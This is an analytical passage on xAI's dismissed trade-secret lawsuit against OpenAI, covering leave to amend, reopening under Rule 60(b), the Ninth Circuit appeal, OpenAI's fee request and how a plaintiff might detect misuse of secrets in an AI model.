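To revive the acquisition theory, xAI has to overturn both the knowledge finding and the passive-receipt holding. Even if an appeals court decided that knowingly hearing a secret counts as acquisition, xAI would still lose if the knowledge finding stood, because its complaint would not plausibly allege that OpenAI knew.

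Reversing only the knowledge finding would leave the acquisition theory blocked but could reopen the one about continued interest. xAI's original complaint placed the presentation on 13 July 2025, twelve days before Li allegedly uploaded the code. If OpenAI realised on 13 July that Li had revealed secrets and kept recruiting him, he might have taken that as encouragement to bring more. xAI would still need to persuade the court that staying in touch with a candidate amounts to encouragement, when employers also do this with candidates they simply want to hire.

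The inducement theory based on OpenAI's question gives xAI a more direct argument. A company that asks for secrets does not receive them passively, and it can hardly claim that it had no reason to know what it was receiving. A court that found this kind of inducement plausible would therefore have trouble dismissing the claims based on either of Lin's other findings.

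## Why the dismissal was final, and the appeal

xAI might have repaired the complaint with one new fact, such as a quote from an interviewer asking Li for Grok 4's unpublished training settings. That would have made each of Lin's objections much weaker. But in June the judge refused to let xAI file a fourth version.

### When a plaintiff gets another chance

Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission, within 21 days of the defendant's answer or motion to dismiss. xAI appears to have used this right in October 2025, since Beck Reed Riden reported that xAI filed its first amended complaint two weeks after OpenAI's motion. Any later amendment requires the defendant's consent or the judge's permission. Under the rule, judges should "freely give leave when justice so requires".

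The Supreme Court explained what this means in *Foman v. Davis* (1962). Foman had sued over her father's estate, saying he had promised her a share if she looked after her mother. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the promise was oral, then refused without explanation to let her seek payment for the care instead. The Supreme Court held that a judge needs a reason to refuse an amendment, such as undue delay, bad faith, unfair harm to the other side, repeated failure to fix defects in earlier versions, or futility, meaning that the amendment would not save the case.

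In February, none of these reasons clearly applied to xAI, which had amended its complaint once, but before Lin had ruled on anything. By June, she had told xAI what was missing, and it had used its chance to respond. She then gave two reasons that are on the *Foman* list. Daily Journal's *OpenAI defeats xAI trade secrets case over recruiting presentation* (2026) reports that she wrote that xAI "has failed to cure the deficiencies", and Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying it would be "futile" to continue.

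The Ninth Circuit gives judges more room to refuse another amendment when a plaintiff has already amended with permission. In *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc* (2009), a securities fraud case, it called their discretion in that situation "particularly broad". It also treated the plaintiffs' failure to fix a known problem as a strong sign that they had no more facts to allege. That inference fits xAI fairly well. If xAI could have alleged that a recruiter asked for code, it would have done so in the March complaint. Instead, it expanded on a presentation it had mentioned from the start.

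Futility is harder to assess. The Ninth Circuit has sometimes said that an amendment is futile only if *no* set of facts could make the claim valid (*Miller v. Rykoff-Sexton*, 1988). Under that test xAI's claim was not futile, because xAI might later find that OpenAI had asked a candidate for secrets, which could make OpenAI liable. But *Miller* was decided before *Twombly*, when complaints needed much less detail. Lin's view makes more sense as a judgment about what xAI offered. It asked for time to look for facts, so she had no proposed amendment to test.

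xAI can find some support in *Eminence Capital v. Aspeon* (2003), where the Ninth Circuit reversed a judge who thought a group of investors had already had enough attempts. The appeals court saw a presumption in favour of letting plaintiffs amend, and thought the investors had a reasonable chance of stating a claim if they tried again. xAI could say that it too deserved more than one attempt after a ruling. It would have a better argument if it could say what it would add.

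### The two requests for more time

During the three weeks xAI had to amend its complaint, it asked Lin to pause the case for six months so that it could investigate. OpenAI called this an attempt to "bully" former employees, Bloomberg Law reported. On 9 March, Lin refused, saying that xAI should have investigated the facts sufficiently before it sued.

xAI then asked for permission to file a further complaint in six months if the March version failed. By then, it hoped, its lawsuit against Li might have produced new evidence against OpenAI. Lin rejected this in the June order for much the same reason, according to heise online: xAI should have obtained its evidence before filing.

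Much of the evidence would be inside OpenAI, which can make this sound unreasonable, but xAI chose when to sue. The DTSA gives a plaintiff three years to sue from the date it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. xAI says it found out about Li's copying on 11 August 2025, so even counting from that day it had until August 2028. It sued OpenAI 27 days after suing Li, but it could have used the Li case to demand evidence from other people before deciding whether to sue OpenAI.

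xAI did have a reason to hurry. If it was right that OpenAI had its training methods, a competitor could do a lot with them in three years, and only a lawsuit could lead to an order stopping it. But a plaintiff that sues early has to rely on what it knows early. Lin had also allowed xAI to start demanding evidence from outsiders in the Li case in September 2025, so by June it had had about nine months to use that power.

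A six-month pause might not have helped, because Li could have invoked the Fifth Amendment and the criminal investigation might have lasted longer than the pause.

A pause would have kept OpenAI a defendant and its new employees under suspicion while xAI looked for facts that could justify the lawsuit. It would have cost OpenAI little in legal fees, because the two sides would have had almost nothing to do. But a judge who grants one such pause would also find it awkward to refuse the next plaintiff who sues on a suspicion.

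xAI had another possible way to buy time, which was to withdraw the case and keep the right to sue again. Under Rule 41, a plaintiff can do this on its own only until the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment. Defendants usually wait to see whether a motion to dismiss succeeds before they answer, but OpenAI had done both at once. xAI would therefore probably have needed OpenAI's agreement or Lin's permission to withdraw, and Lin could have attached conditions. Press accounts mention no such request.

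### What "with prejudice" prevents

A dismissal with prejudice counts as a final judgment on the merits, even though nobody has tested any evidence. The Supreme Court said this about dismissals for failure to state a claim in *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981). Under the doctrine of *claim preclusion*, the losing side cannot sue the same defendant again over the same events.

The doctrine usually bars any claim the plaintiff could have brought over the same events, not only those in the complaint, so xAI could not expect to start again by suing over Li's presentation under California's trade-secret act. New evidence does not normally lift the bar. The Ninth Circuit has recognised an exception if the defendant caused the plaintiff's ignorance through misrepresentation or concealment (*Western Systems v. Ulloa*, 1992), but keeping a company's internal messages private does not by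 itself count as concealment.

The judgment does not affect xAI's lawsuit against Li, and xAI might also be able to sue Fraiture. He would probably argue that a judgment in favour of his employer protects him too, and courts sometimes extend a judgment to people closely connected with the winner. But Lin's reasons for dismissing the case do not excuse the copying he allegedly did while still working at xAI.

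OpenAI's future conduct is a further exception. Claim preclusion generally does not cover wrongs that take place after the plaintiff files the relevant complaint, which xAI did on 17 March 2026. If someone at OpenAI started using a stolen xAI file in 2027, xAI could argue that this was a new misappropriation. OpenAI would reply that it was a continuation of the old one. The DTSA treats continuing misappropriation as a single claim, which helps OpenAI a little, though that rule applies only to the Act's three-year time limit.

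As a compromise, Lin could have dismissed the case *without* prejudice. xAI could then have sued OpenAI again if the Li case produced evidence, as long as it met the three-year limit. That would have avoided most of the unfairness of shutting out a plaintiff before it could see the evidence. But it would also have left OpenAI exposed to a third attempt at a theory that had failed twice, and given xAI much of what it wanted from the six-month request. Lin's decision to dismiss with prejudice seems defensible, but it is the part of the ruling that would look worst if damaging evidence emerged.

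### If the Li case produces evidence against OpenAI

If, hypothetically, Li handed over a message in early 2027 in which an OpenAI interviewer told him to bring Grok 4's training settings, xAI would have to persuade Lin to set aside her judgment before it could file a new complaint. It would have to do so under Rule 60(b), which lists the grounds for reopening a finished case.

One ground is newly discovered evidence. xAI would have to show that it could not, with reasonable diligence, have found the message in time to ask for a new trial, which a party must do within 28 days of the judgment. Lin might be sceptical, because she has already said twice that xAI should have investigated sooner. But xAI would have a decent answer, because it had asked for time to get exactly this kind of evidence, and the people who had the message had every reason not to volunteer it. xAI would also have to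 show that the message would probably have changed the result, and the invented one surely would have.

Another ground is fraud or misconduct by the opposing party. OpenAI told the court that Li gave no interview presentation on 13 July 2025. If he did give one, and OpenAI knew, xAI might argue that OpenAI had misled the court. But the misconduct must have kept the losing side from fairly presenting its case, and OpenAI's denial did not do that, because Lin assumed that the presentation took place and dismissed the complaint anyway.

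Both grounds have a deadline of one year from the judgment, or roughly the middle of 2027, and an appeal does not extend it. While the appeal is pending, Lin could deny a motion to reopen or indicate that she would grant it, but she could not grant it until the appeals court sent the case back.

After the first year, xAI would be left with Rule 60(b)'s final clause, which allows relief for "any other reason that justifies relief". Courts reserve this for extraordinary circumstances. In *BLOM Bank v. Honickman* (2025), victims of attacks by Hamas had sued a Lebanese bank and lost because their complaint was inadequate. They then asked the court to reopen the case so that they could amend the complaint. An appeals court thought the trial judge should have given weight to Rule 15's generous standard for amendment. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a plaintiff must meet Rule 60(b)'s strict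 standard before Rule 15's applies.

The *BLOM Bank* plaintiffs had turned down earlier chances to amend, which made them less sympathetic than xAI would be. Even so, the decision makes a new fact about OpenAI much harder for xAI to use after the June judgment than it was in February, when xAI could have simply added it to the next complaint. Now xAI would also have to explain why it hadn't found the fact earlier, and would probably have to file a motion within a year of the judgment.

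### The appeal to the Ninth Circuit

xAI gave notice of its appeal on 13 July 2026, and MLex reported its opening brief on 24 August. The brief accuses OpenAI of a coordinated campaign to poach xAI's engineers and acquire trade secrets through them. It argues that Lin misapplied the DTSA and improperly discounted corroborating allegations from former xAI employees. By early December no decision had been reported. Civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit often take more than a year, so xAI may have to decide whether to use Rule 60(b) before it knows whether it has won the appeal.

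The appeals court will review the dismissal *de novo*, meaning that its judges read the complaint for themselves and owe Lin's reading no deference. They must make the same assumptions in xAI's favour that she did. This helps xAI, because it only has to persuade three other judges to draw a different inference, not show that Lin was unreasonable. Whether passive receipt can ever count as acquisition is a question of statutory interpretation, on which a trial judge's view also carries no special weight.

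Fresh review also has a drawback for xAI, because the court can uphold the dismissal for any reason the record supports. It could therefore rule for OpenAI without settling the passive-receipt question. xAI also can't easily widen the case on appeal. An amended complaint replaces the one before it, so the judges will ordinarily consider only what xAI alleged in March. The argument in the brief about a coordinated campaign will help xAI little if the March complaint left out the facts behind it.

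An appeals court defers more to the refusal of leave to amend. It reverses such a refusal only for an *abuse of discretion*, for example if the judge applied the wrong legal test or reached a result that nobody could reasonably defend. If judges could reasonably disagree about whether xAI deserved another attempt, Lin's decision stands. The Ninth Circuit does, however, look afresh at whether an amendment would be futile, as it explained in *Swoben v. United Healthcare* (2016). Even if it disagreed with Lin about futility, it could still accept her other reason, that xAI had failed to fix the complaint when it had the chance.

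If xAI wins on the dismissal, the case returns to the trial court and probably moves on to discovery, at least on the theory that succeeded. If it wins only on leave to amend, it can file another complaint but will have to add something new, which the Li case might have provided by then. Challenging the dismissal looks more promising because of the standard of review, although the judges would have to give OpenAI's interview more weight than Lin did.

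### OpenAI's request for its legal fees

On the day xAI gave notice of its appeal, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit "should never have been filed", as quoted by The Next Web. OpenAI's lawyers said that xAI had sued as a tactic to discourage employees from joining a competitor, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

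In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Under the DTSA, however, a judge may award reasonable fees to the winner if the other side brought its misappropriation claim "in bad faith" (18 U.S.C. § 1836(b)(3)(D)). OpenAI had prepared for a fee request from the beginning. The last of the fourteen defences in its October 2025 answer was that xAI's claims were "frivolous, unreasonable, and brought in bad faith".

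The statute doesn't define bad faith, and the law firm Beck Reed Riden found that appeals courts describe it differently. The Fourth Circuit asks whether the claim had any chance of success. The Seventh also considers whether the claim was brought for an improper purpose such as harassment. In *Recoop v. Outliers* (2025), a federal judge in New York surveyed the decisions and concluded that most courts require both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive. The Ninth Circuit reversed a fee award in *RJB Wholesale v. Castleberry* (2019) because, in the firm's summary, a meritless claim is not enough without evidence of improper motive or intentional abuse.

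Losing on a motion to dismiss therefore doesn't show bad faith. In *Design Gaps v. Hall* (2024), a federal court in North Carolina dismissed a DTSA claim because the plaintiff had not identified a trade secret, but refused to award fees. The court said "transparently flawed" pleadings do not by themselves prove dishonest intent.

OpenAI can point to Lin's two statements that xAI should have investigated before suing, and to the employees xAI named without accusing them of anything. This is some evidence that xAI was careless about whom it accused, and perhaps that it wanted to frighten people who were thinking of leaving. But xAI had reasons to be suspicious, since Li and Fraiture had allegedly copied its code within a week of each other, shortly before they were due to move to OpenAI. A company in that position could honestly believe that its competitor was involved and also be glad if the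 lawsuit discouraged its staff from leaving. Under the two-part test, wanting to discourage departures would not be enough if the belief had a reasonable basis.

The fee motion looks more likely to fail than succeed, though Lin knows both cases well and has been unimpressed with xAI's preparation. No ruling had been reported by early December. She could also wait for the Ninth Circuit, since if it reversed her judgment, OpenAI would no longer be the winner and could not claim fees based on that judgment.

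## How a plaintiff can plead what only the defendant knows

Lin faulted xAI for suing before it had the facts, but a company in xAI's position may have no lawful way to get them first. OpenAI's recruiters know what they asked candidates for, and its engineers know what went into its models. A plaintiff can usually question them only in discovery, which it gets only if its complaint already contains some of the facts it wants to ask about. xAI's lawyers complained of this at the February hearing. It is probably the best general objection to Lin's rulings, because a company whose secrets really had ended up in a competitor's model would face the same difficulty.

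Courts make some allowance for plaintiffs when only the defendant has the relevant facts. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted that plaintiffs in that position may plead on information and belief. In *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc.* (2023), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California repeated a rule from one of his earlier cases that it is unreasonable to make a plaintiff set out "the precise ways" in which a competitor used its secrets when only the competitor knows.

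A plaintiff doesn't have to explain *how* a competitor used a secret, but still has to give some reason to think that the competitor did. OpenAI made this point in its October 2025 motion by quoting *Twombly*'s requirement that the facts "raise a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence".

### Who would pay for a looser rule

If Lin had let the case continue on suspicion, xAI could have asked for OpenAI's training code, experiment records and the messages of employees hired from xAI. A court can restrict the most sensitive material to outside lawyers and experts, which reduces the risk of a leak to a competitor but not the expense of discovery. Discovery would also have harmed the new employees. OpenAI had asked Lin to strike passages of the original complaint about five named people, because xAI alleged only that they had changed jobs. Engineers who expect a job change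 to lead to a search of their phones may decide to stay, and California's law on noncompetes exists to keep people free to move.

This concern became more pressing in August 2025, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* that California's rule on identifying secrets before discovery does not apply to DTSA claims. White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California* reports that a federal trial judge had struck nine of the eleven secrets alleged by Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company suing another, for failing to meet that rule. The Ninth Circuit called dismissal "a harsh penalty" for failing to comply with a pretrial order, as quoted in Cooley's *Impact of Ninth Circuit's Recent Decision in Federal Trade Secret Cases* (2025).

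The decision did not help xAI, whose problem was pleading misappropriation. But it removes one of the limits on what a plaintiff can search for under the federal act, so an innocent competitor depends more on the plausibility test for protection.

This answer is convincing for broad searches but weaker for narrow ones. Reading the messages one recruiter sent to two engineers in July 2025 would have taken OpenAI very little effort and might have settled the inducement question. Judges can order limited discovery early, and Apple got some in the *Rivos* case while the motions to dismiss were pending. Lin could have considered something similar, although xAI asked her in March for a six-month pause instead.

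Some of the evidence of inducement was also outside OpenAI. Li was part of the conversation with the recruiter, and xAI had evidently seen some of it, since it could quote her. But only people inside OpenAI might have known about use, for example if an engineer there had entered xAI's settings into a training run.

### Why use is hard to see in an AI model

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers. If a team trains one on a stolen mixture of practice problems, the mixture shapes them through a huge number of small adjustments, but an outsider can't simply read it back out. Another team could use the same mixture with different data and end up with quite different numbers, and a third could get equally good results from a mixture it worked out itself. ChatGPT's customers see only its answers, not the numbers.

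Beck Reed Riden called this a "black box" problem and connected it to AI companies' statements about their own models. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged in May 2024 that the company had not solved interpretability, meaning it could not trace a model's output back to the decisions behind it. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn how little developers understand their own systems.

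That is true, but xAI's problem was slightly different. Engineers write training code, choose settings and log experiments in ordinary files that other engineers can read. If OpenAI had used xAI's code, those files might well contain evidence of it, even if nobody could explain how the resulting model solves an equation. A plaintiff also doesn't have to trace a stolen method to a particular ability to establish use under the DTSA, although that link would matter when a court calculated damages. The opacity of AI models therefore hurts plaintiffs most before discovery, when they can examine only the product.

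Changes in the product are hard to interpret as evidence because AI companies regularly release improvements. If ChatGPT got better at complex reasoning in the months after Li's alleged presentation, we would expect that from a company already working on the problem. By xAI's own account, OpenAI was preparing an update before it allegedly learned anything from Li.

### What other plaintiffs could see from outside

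Misuse is easier to infer from a simpler product. Beck Reed Riden cited *Yeiser v. Teknor Apex* (2017), in which a company that had never managed to make a compact garden hose released one after receiving the plaintiff's confidential designs. In *Applied Biological Laboratories v. Diomics* (2021), the defendant had no experience in the industry before it suddenly released a competing product. Both claims survived motions to dismiss. Patent filings can also help, as they did in *3D Systems v. Wynne* (2022), but applications normally stay confidential for 18 months, so a plaintiff in a hurry may sue long before they are published.

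The best-known example involving AI is *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019). WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former hardware director, Huang, of taking its code to two closely related competitors, AllRide and Zhong Zhi Xing. He had copied 1,192 files to a USB drive and wiped a work laptop days before he left in August 2018. Ten weeks after his last day, the competitors showed a video of a car driving with nobody in the driver's seat, stopping for pedestrians and passing slower vehicles. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed those abilities independently in ten weeks, even with a full research staff already in place. The competitors had also mounted their radar at the front centre of the roof, where WeRide's code needed it to be. Most companies put it elsewhere, and the position had no inherent benefit.

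Davila granted a preliminary injunction, an order that restricts the parties before trial. Jones Day's *Court Grants Rare Preliminary Injunction* (2019) reported that the injunction barred any use or disclosure of the secrets and came with expedited discovery. To get it, WeRide had to show with evidence that it would probably win, which is much harder than writing a plausible complaint.

It had one advantage over xAI, though. The competitors argued that they might have begun work earlier but offered no evidence, and Davila counted that against them. A judge reading a complaint can't hold a lack of evidence against the defendant, because the defendant doesn't have to produce anything at that stage.

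Davila also thought the competitors' other engineers should have realised that Huang had brought technology with him, which helped WeRide show knowledge. But he refused to find that WeRide would probably win its trade-secret claim against its former chief executive. WeRide suspected the executive of controlling the competitors, but had little evidence beyond press reports and his acquaintance with their founders. In 2020 Davila ruled against AllRide as punishment for destroying evidence. Courthouse News reported that the case ended in a settlement.

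xAI would have difficulty making the same argument about speed against OpenAI. Ten weeks is suspicious for a newcomer, but OpenAI had been building language models for years. A shared oddity, like the position of the radar, would be more useful because its value as evidence does not depend on how skilled the defendant already was.

Autodesk could point to an even more telling oddity when it sued ZWCAD, a Chinese company, for copying its design program AutoCAD. ZWCAD's product allegedly had the same bugs, including an unusual error in shading certain shapes that also appeared in the 2007 and 2008 versions of AutoCAD. Two companies are unlikely to make the same strange mistake independently, even if they might write the same useful feature. Davila let the claim go ahead in *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al* (N.D. Cal. 2015).

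About a year into that lawsuit, a man who said he had been a project manager on the ZWCAD product heard about it and offered to help prove the copying, according to the court's *Order Denying Motion to Appoint Neutral Expert*. He worried that ZWCAD would sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement. The companies settled in November 2015, and ZWCAD admitted wrongdoing, according to Autodesk's account in Law360's *Autodesk, Inc. v. ZWCAD Software Co., Ltd. et al*. A lawsuit can therefore bring out witnesses a plaintiff could not have found beforehand, though Autodesk had noticed the bugs without inside help.

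Apple had no product to examine when it sued Rivos, a secretive chip start-up that had hired nearly fifty of its employees. Apple alleged that several of them had taken confidential files. One had moved 390 gigabytes off his work computer after accepting Rivos's offer, though about half was personal photos and videos. Judge Davila let the DTSA claim continue against him and two other engineers who had allegedly copied files just before leaving, but dismissed it against two more. One of those two had been making weekly backups since before Rivos approached him, and Apple did not say when the other had saved his files.

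Davila also dismissed the claim against Rivos, for reasons much like Lin's. The engineers had not yet joined Rivos when they allegedly took the files, and Apple did not allege that Rivos had done anything to encourage them. Apple also acknowledged in its complaint that Rivos's chief executive had told recruits not to keep Apple's confidential information.

By then, early discovery had produced stronger evidence. Apple said that the engineer with the backups had admitted deliberately keeping some documents as references for future work and looking at them at Rivos. Davila would not consider this because it wasn't in the complaint, but Apple told him it had more facts to add, and he gave it leave to amend. Apple and six former employees later dropped their claims against one another, according to Proskauer's *Trade Secret Wars Continue with Tech Companies Battling for Talent*. Engadget's *Apple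 reaches possible settlement with the startup it sued* reported that Apple had eventually negotiated a deal with Rivos that would allow a forensic examination of the start-up's systems.

Davila's ruling on the three engineers is in tension with Lin's February decision. He inferred that they had used Apple's information, or were using it, because they had taken so much just before leaving and were doing similar work at Rivos. Lin presumed that Fraiture was doing similar work at OpenAI, and he had allegedly copied xAI's code the day after accepting OpenAI's job offer, but she would not infer that he used it.

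Apple's case differed from xAI's. Davila was considering claims against the engineers themselves, and he treated threatened use as enough. Apple had also stopped arguing that Rivos itself used the secrets, so Davila did not have to decide whether his inference about the engineers could make their employer liable. xAI had at first alleged that Fraiture deleted his copy before starting at OpenAI. Still, a judge who followed Davila's reasoning might have let xAI's vicarious claim over Fraiture go ahead.

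Lin herself allowed a claim against a new company to proceed in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*. Two former employees of Flexport, a logistics company, had founded Freightmate. Dinzeo (2025) reported in *Judge casts doubt on Flexport's US trade secrets claim against AI rival* that Lin sounded sceptical at a hearing in June 2025 and pressed Flexport to explain how shipping documents fed into ChatGPT could be a trade secret. She allowed the claim five weeks later. Flexport had alleged that its former employees kept files and that Freightmate quickly launched a similar product, as OpenAI's motion stressed.

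The allegation that Freightmate had kept files was fairly safe. FreightWaves' *Flexport lawsuit accuses Freightmate AI of copyright infringement* quotes what looks like Freightmate's own explanation, that the files "were inadvertently retained and not accessed or used". Freightmate also argued that its founders had done none of the work on its product while employed at Flexport, according to Revill in *Freightmate AI seeks dismissal of Flexport copyright lawsuit*. That would not rule out their using the files after they left. It presumably also helped Flexport that the people it accused were running Freightmate, so the company could hardly claim not to know what they knew. The dispute appears to be unresolved, and The Loadstar's *Flexport-Freightmate case tests ownership of AI freight data and workflows* described it as a continuing legal battle.

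### xAI's allegations with one fact changed

Each variation below adds one invented fact to those xAI alleged. Lin has not ruled on anything like these variations, so what follows is analysis.

If the OpenAI recruiter had written to Li on 24 July 2025, "Can you bring the training code?", and he had copied it the next day, xAI could have pleaded inducement, even if the code never reached OpenAI and Li never worked there. The use of Signal would then seem like a way to hide the request, and Fraiture's dealings with the same recruiter would be a reason to suspect that she had asked him too. If the request had instead come on 26 July, it could not have prompted the copying, and xAI could have relied on it only as encouragement to hand the files over.

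If that message did not exist but Li had shown OpenAI's engineers a slide on 13 July with xAI's name, the words "confidential material" and the exact settings for training Grok 4, Lin's innocent explanations for the label would be hard to believe. xAI would then have a good answer to her finding on knowledge.

On Lin's reading of the statute, passive receipt would still not be enough for an acquisition claim. xAI would have to add a further fact, such as an engineer asking for a copy. The slide might better support the theory that OpenAI's continued interest encouraged Li to take the code, since OpenAI would have known what he was willing to reveal. If OpenAI later used the settings, the slide would also make it hard for the company to deny knowing where they came from.

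The last hypothetical keeps xAI's account of the recruiting and adds that a programming tool OpenAI released in December 2025 displayed an error message with a peculiar misspelling that also appears in xAI's private code. xAI could then base a claim on OpenAI's use of the code. If Fraiture had put the code in the tool as part of his job, OpenAI could be vicariously liable. If the code had come from Li, who never worked at OpenAI, xAI would need to allege that OpenAI knew or had reason to know where it came from.

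xAI would have to check for duller explanations first. Both companies might have copied the line from the same public software, or one of xAI's founders might have brought it from OpenAI years earlier.

A shared oddity in the two chatbots' answers would be weaker evidence than one in their software. A developer can train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation, and the new model may reproduce the other's quirks. Musk testified in his own case against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. If ChatGPT and Grok made the same strange mistake, the cause might be that xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's answers.

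If an OpenAI model reproduced a long passage from a private xAI document, that would be harder to explain away. Beck Reed Riden described an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o and two other models some extra training and then prompted them with plot summaries. The models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books, with single passages of more than 460 words. So a model can retain text from its training data, and a plaintiff might be able to extract it. But that would show only that the document had reached OpenAI's training data. An xAI employee might have pasted it into ChatGPT, in which case it could be there without anyone at OpenAI knowing.
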